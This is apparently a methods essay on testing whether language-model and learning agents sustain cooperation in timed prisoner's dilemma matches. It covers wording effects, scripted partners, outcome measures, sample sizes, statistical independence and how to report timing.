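Wording can affect a language model more than the lag does. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four older models play 50-round prisoner's dilemmas against copies of themselves. When the options were named Cooperate and Defect, the three larger models cooperated in every round. With the names Circle and Square, those models' average cooperation rates fell to between 36 and 52 percent. The smallest model, Llama-3-8B, cooperated 2 percent of the time when the prompt named the game, and 51 percent when it presented the same payoffs and labels as a neutral task.

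The story around the payoffs can also affect cooperation. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that models cooperate 31 percentage points more when the story is about sharing with friends than when it is about business. This estimate is rough because it relies on rates reconstructed from earlier publications. The effect also varies by model. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, presenting a public-goods game as a community project left Llama-3.3-70B's contributions at about 94 percent but reduced the share of free-riders among o1-mini agents from 69 to 46 percent.

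No single wording is a neutral baseline. It is better to write 64 versions of the instructions by combining four pairs of neutral labels, two orders of listing them, four stories and two payoff scales (the basic payoffs and ten times as much). Every cell uses each of the 64 versions once. If a story raises cooperation by the same amount at every lag, it doesn't distort the comparison between cells.

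The simulator also gives the agents random starting choices, as Friedman and Oprea's software did. In every cell, 16 matches start from each of the four possible combinations. Both agents see the starting choices and can change them before the first round counts. Without random starting choices, two agents that always open with cooperation would never have to establish it.

The form of the match record also matters, because a full list of choices is much longer after 60 rounds than after eight. Listing only the changes of choice, each with its time, avoids most of this difference. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) treats how past play is represented as something to vary, alongside plain, moral and risk-focused instructions. A tester could repeat the main comparison with a full list of choices to see whether the result holds.

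### What a scripted partner reveals and hides

Two agents that both defect from the start may have misunderstood the game, or each may expect the other to defect. A scripted partner helps distinguish these explanations. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) used one with 100 students at the University of California, Irvine. Each student played 24 matches against a computer program and knew that it used grim trigger. The students had to pass a quiz on the payoffs, the program's strategy and the random ending, and the screen showed what the program would do in the coming round.

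Each player earned 75 points for mutual cooperation, 30 for mutual defection and 120 for defecting while the other cooperated. Defecting therefore gained 45 points at once and lost 45 in each later round, so cooperating was better when the continuation probability δ was above 0.5. Duffy and colleagues used six probabilities, four below that threshold and two above it, for four matches each. A student who maximised expected earnings would have cooperated throughout eight matches and defected throughout the other 16.

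First-round cooperation rose from 9.5 percent at δ = 0.1 to 76 percent at δ = 0.7. This is a much stronger response than in experiments where people play each other, probably because the students didn't have to guess their partner's strategy. They still cooperated more often than the best plan required, in 48 percent of first rounds instead of 33 percent. Only two of the 100 students followed the best plan throughout.

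The design also exposed mistakes that are hard to identify when two people play each other. Just over half of the students cooperated at least once after defecting in the same match, which is pointless against grim trigger. Others cooperated at first and then defected, apparently hoping that round would be the last. Duffy and colleagues call this sniping. Students who scored higher on a test of careful reasoning made fewer mistakes of the first kind.

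Duffy and colleagues chose grim trigger partly for this reason, since returning to cooperation can be a good move against tit-for-tat. Using a scripted partner makes the benchmark clear, but it also removes much of what makes cooperation difficult. Participants didn't have to judge their partner's intentions, and few people are likely to feel generous or loyal towards a program. A high score against a scripted partner therefore shows that an agent can respond to known incentives, but not that it would trust another agent.

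For the worked design, the tester tells the agent that its partner uses grim trigger. The agent's average points in a match of known length are then:

| Agent's plan | 60 rounds | 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, then defect in the last round | 10.13 | 11.00 |
| Cooperate throughout | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Defect throughout | 4.23 | 5.75 |

An agent that defects throughout has either misunderstood the match or isn't trying to maximise its points. If it cooperates here but defects against a copy of itself, it probably doesn't trust the copy to cooperate. With a random ending, cooperating is the better plan when δ is above 8/14 (about 0.57). Matches with δ at 0.4 and 0.75 would show whether the agent recognises the difference.

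Two more scripts measure behaviour that may never come up between real agents. One defects for a single round at the halfway point, and is also useful when reports are noisy. The other starts by defecting and then copies the agent, so the two cooperate only if the agent cooperates first.

### Partners and understanding

A model's results with copies of itself may not carry over to other partners. In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's experiment, the three larger models cooperated in every round with copies of themselves and with each other. When paired with Llama-3-8B, which defected almost every time, they soon defected too. If the test had included only copies, the larger models would have looked like unconditional cooperators. Testers should therefore also pair each model with every other model, and swap which one the prompt lists as the first player.

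A tester can use a quiz to check that a language model understands the payoffs and the clock. For example, the tester could ask what an agent would earn in an eight-round match if it defected from round 7 and its partner copied it from round 8. The answer is (6 × 10 + 18 + 4)/8, or 10.25 points. The tester could also ask when the partner can first respond and how much time will then remain. These questions might lead the model to think about retaliation, so the tester should ask them in a separate conversation. A reinforcement-learning agent can't take a quiz, but its results against grim trigger serve a similar purpose.

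Researchers can check the test by running simple programs on it. Wang and colleagues included a rule-based bot and a random player in ROAR. The bot's average score was 0.31 when the game waited for each action and 0.34 when it advanced every 40 milliseconds, while Gemini-3.1 Pro's fell from 0.87 to 0.34. The bot answers almost instantly, so its steady score suggests that the game was no harder at that speed and that Gemini's score fell because it acted too late. In the cooperation test, two random players should both cooperate in about 25 percent of rounds at every lag. Any other result probably means the software has a fault.

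### Measures

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Mutual cooperation rate | Share of the match during which all agents cooperate at once |
| Time to first cooperation | Seconds until all agents first cooperate at once |
| Response time | Seconds from a partner's defection to the agent's own |
| Time of last cooperation | Second at which mutual cooperation ends for good |
| Recovery | Share of breakdowns before the last ten seconds after which mutual cooperation returns |
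| Missed deadlines | Share of rounds in which the simulator had to use a default action |
| Total variation | Sum of all changes in an agent's choice; with two options, the number of switches |

Some pairs never cooperate, so they have no time to first cooperation. Recording their time as 60 seconds would confuse never cooperating with cooperating late, so the tester should report the number of these pairs separately. Total variation also needs adjusting when cells differ in the number of rounds. An agent has 59 chances to switch in 60 rounds but only seven in eight rounds, so it is fairer to compare the share of chances it takes.

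The following two invented matches show why the cooperation rate isn't enough. Each has ten ticks, C stands for cooperate and D for defect.

| Match | Agent | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C C C C C C D D D D |
| 1 | B | C C C C C C C D D D |
| 2 | A | D D C C C D D C C C |
| 2 | B | D D C C C C D C C C |

In both matches, A cooperates 60 percent of the time and B 70 percent, and the mutual cooperation rate is 60 percent. A earns 9.0 points and B earns 7.2 in each match. In both, A defects first and B responds one tick later.

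The other measures differ completely:

| Measure | Match 1 | Match 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First tick of mutual cooperation | 1 | 3 |
| Last tick of mutual cooperation | 6 | 10 |
| Breakdowns repaired | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Total switches by both agents | 2 | 6 |

The first pair starts out cooperating but never recovers from one defection. The second pair has to establish cooperation, then loses it but restores it within two ticks. If the matches continued, the second pair would be much more likely to cooperate.

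### How many matches

The number of matches depends on how much results vary within a cell and how small a difference the tester wants to detect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference d between two cells at the usual 5 percent significance level, each cell needs about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/d²

independent matches, where σ is the standard deviation of the mutual cooperation rate across matches. If σ is 0.3 and d is 0.15, n is 63. The 64 versions of the instructions are just enough.

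Nishimoto and colleagues ran ten matches at each delay. With the same standard deviation, ten matches per cell can reliably detect only differences of about 0.38 or more. A true difference of 0.15 would be statistically significant in about one experiment in five.

The σ of 0.3 is an assumption. If half the pairs cooperated throughout and the others never did, σ would be 0.5 and each cell would need 175 matches. The individual decisions in Friedman and Oprea's *Replication data for: A Continuous Dilemma* (2012) can be used to calculate σ for humans at each lag. A pilot of about 20 matches per cell would give a first estimate for the agents.

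Testing whether a feature changes the effect of speed takes more matches. For example, to find out whether fast play helps groups of four less than pairs, the tester has to compare two differences. Detecting a gap of 0.15 between them takes about 126 matches in each of the four cells. Making many comparisons also leads to false positives. Comparing each of the 14 added cells with the basic game would produce 0.7 false positives on average even if none of the cells had any effect. The tester should name the main comparison in advance and treat surprising results in other comparisons as reasons for a new experiment.

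### What counts as independent

The calculation assumes that every match is an independent observation. Individual agents and rounds are not independent, because the two agents in a match respond to each other and each round depends on earlier ones. Han and colleagues therefore treat the pair as the unit when they calculate uncertainty.

Whether 64 matches between copies of one model count as independent depends on the claim being tested. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) notes that replies to the same prompt in fresh conversations may be independent draws from that model, but aren't like replies from different people. Sixty-four matches with a single prompt can therefore support a precise statement about how the model behaves with that prompt, but not about how it would behave with another wording. If the model's output has no randomness, all 64 matches may be identical.

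For a claim about the model across wordings, the wordings are the units of analysis. Suppose a tester uses eight wordings with eight matches each, and matches with the same wording have a correlation of 0.3. *GYROval* (2026) takes its formula for the loss of information from survey research: 1 + ρ(n − 1), where ρ is the correlation and n is the number of matches per wording. Here it equals 3.1, so the 64 matches provide only as much information as about 21 independent ones and can detect a difference of about 0.26. Using the same wordings in every cell recovers part of this loss, as long as each wording has a similar effect at every lag.

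The 64 versions are closer to independent because each appears only once per cell, but 16 of them share each story. With one match per version, the tester can't separate the effect of wording from the model's own randomness. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) recommends repeated sampling to separate the two. Playing 16 of the versions four times each in one cell would give a rough estimate.

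*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) explains that for a claim about language models in general, the unit of analysis is the model. Testing 11 to 20 models is common, but *GYROval* warns that with so few, a nominal 5 percent test gives false positives 8 to 12 percent of the time. Reporting each model separately is safer, and it also shows opposite reactions that an average can hide. In Han and colleagues' results, the pooled cooperation rate changed by 15 percentage points across the payoff scales, while three of the five models each changed by more than that.

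With reinforcement learning, the unit of analysis is usually the training run. A thousand matches between the same two trained agents give a precise measure of how that pair behaves, but they count as only one observation of what the training method produces.

### Reporting the clock

A reader can't interpret a cooperation rate without knowing how time passed in the match. The report should state:

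- the length of the match in simulated seconds and in rounds, and what agents knew about the ending;
- whether the simulator waited for replies, and whether points accrued while it waited;
- when each agent saw a partner's switch and when its own reply took effect;
- the action that replaced a late or unreadable reply, and how often this happened;
- the median response time and the time within which 90 percent of replies arrived;
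- for trained agents, the tick and the discount rate per second during training.

The slower replies matter because an agent with a short median reply time can still miss many deadlines. GPT-5.4's median reply time in ROAR was 1.46 seconds, and 90 percent of its replies arrived within 1.95 seconds. It would miss a 1.5-second deadline almost half the time and a two-second deadline less than a tenth of the time.

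Han and colleagues set a good example by clearly reporting how they handled unreadable replies. Their software asked again up to twice and then recorded a defection, and they required such defections to make up no more than 2 percent of choices in any run. Readers can therefore tell that this rule could only lower the measured cooperation rate, and can work out the largest possible reduction.

### What each result would mean

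| Result | Conclusion it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation falls as the lag grows, across most wordings | Reaction speed affects this agent's cooperation at these payoffs | Whether it works out the incentives or follows a learned pattern |
| Cooperation is the same at all five lags | The agent doesn't adjust to the lag | Whether it misunderstands the clock or ignores it |
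| Cooperation is high at zero lag and absent at every other lag | The agent behaves as if it reasons backwards from the known end | Whether a random ending restores cooperation, as this explanation predicts |
| The agent cooperates with a known grim trigger but not with its copy | It can respond to retaliation but seems to expect defection | Whether experience with cooperative partners would change this |
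| Cooperation falls only when the clock keeps running | Late replies are the main cause | How the agent would behave if it were faster |
| The effect of speed appears with only one story | The story and the lag act together | Whether speed matters in other settings |

If an agent reproduced the students' median cooperation at every lag, the tester could say that speed changes the agent's average cooperation about as much as it changed theirs. To claim that the agent plays as people do, the tester would also have to show that it takes about as long as the students did to establish cooperation, repairs most breakdowns and stops cooperating at a similar time.
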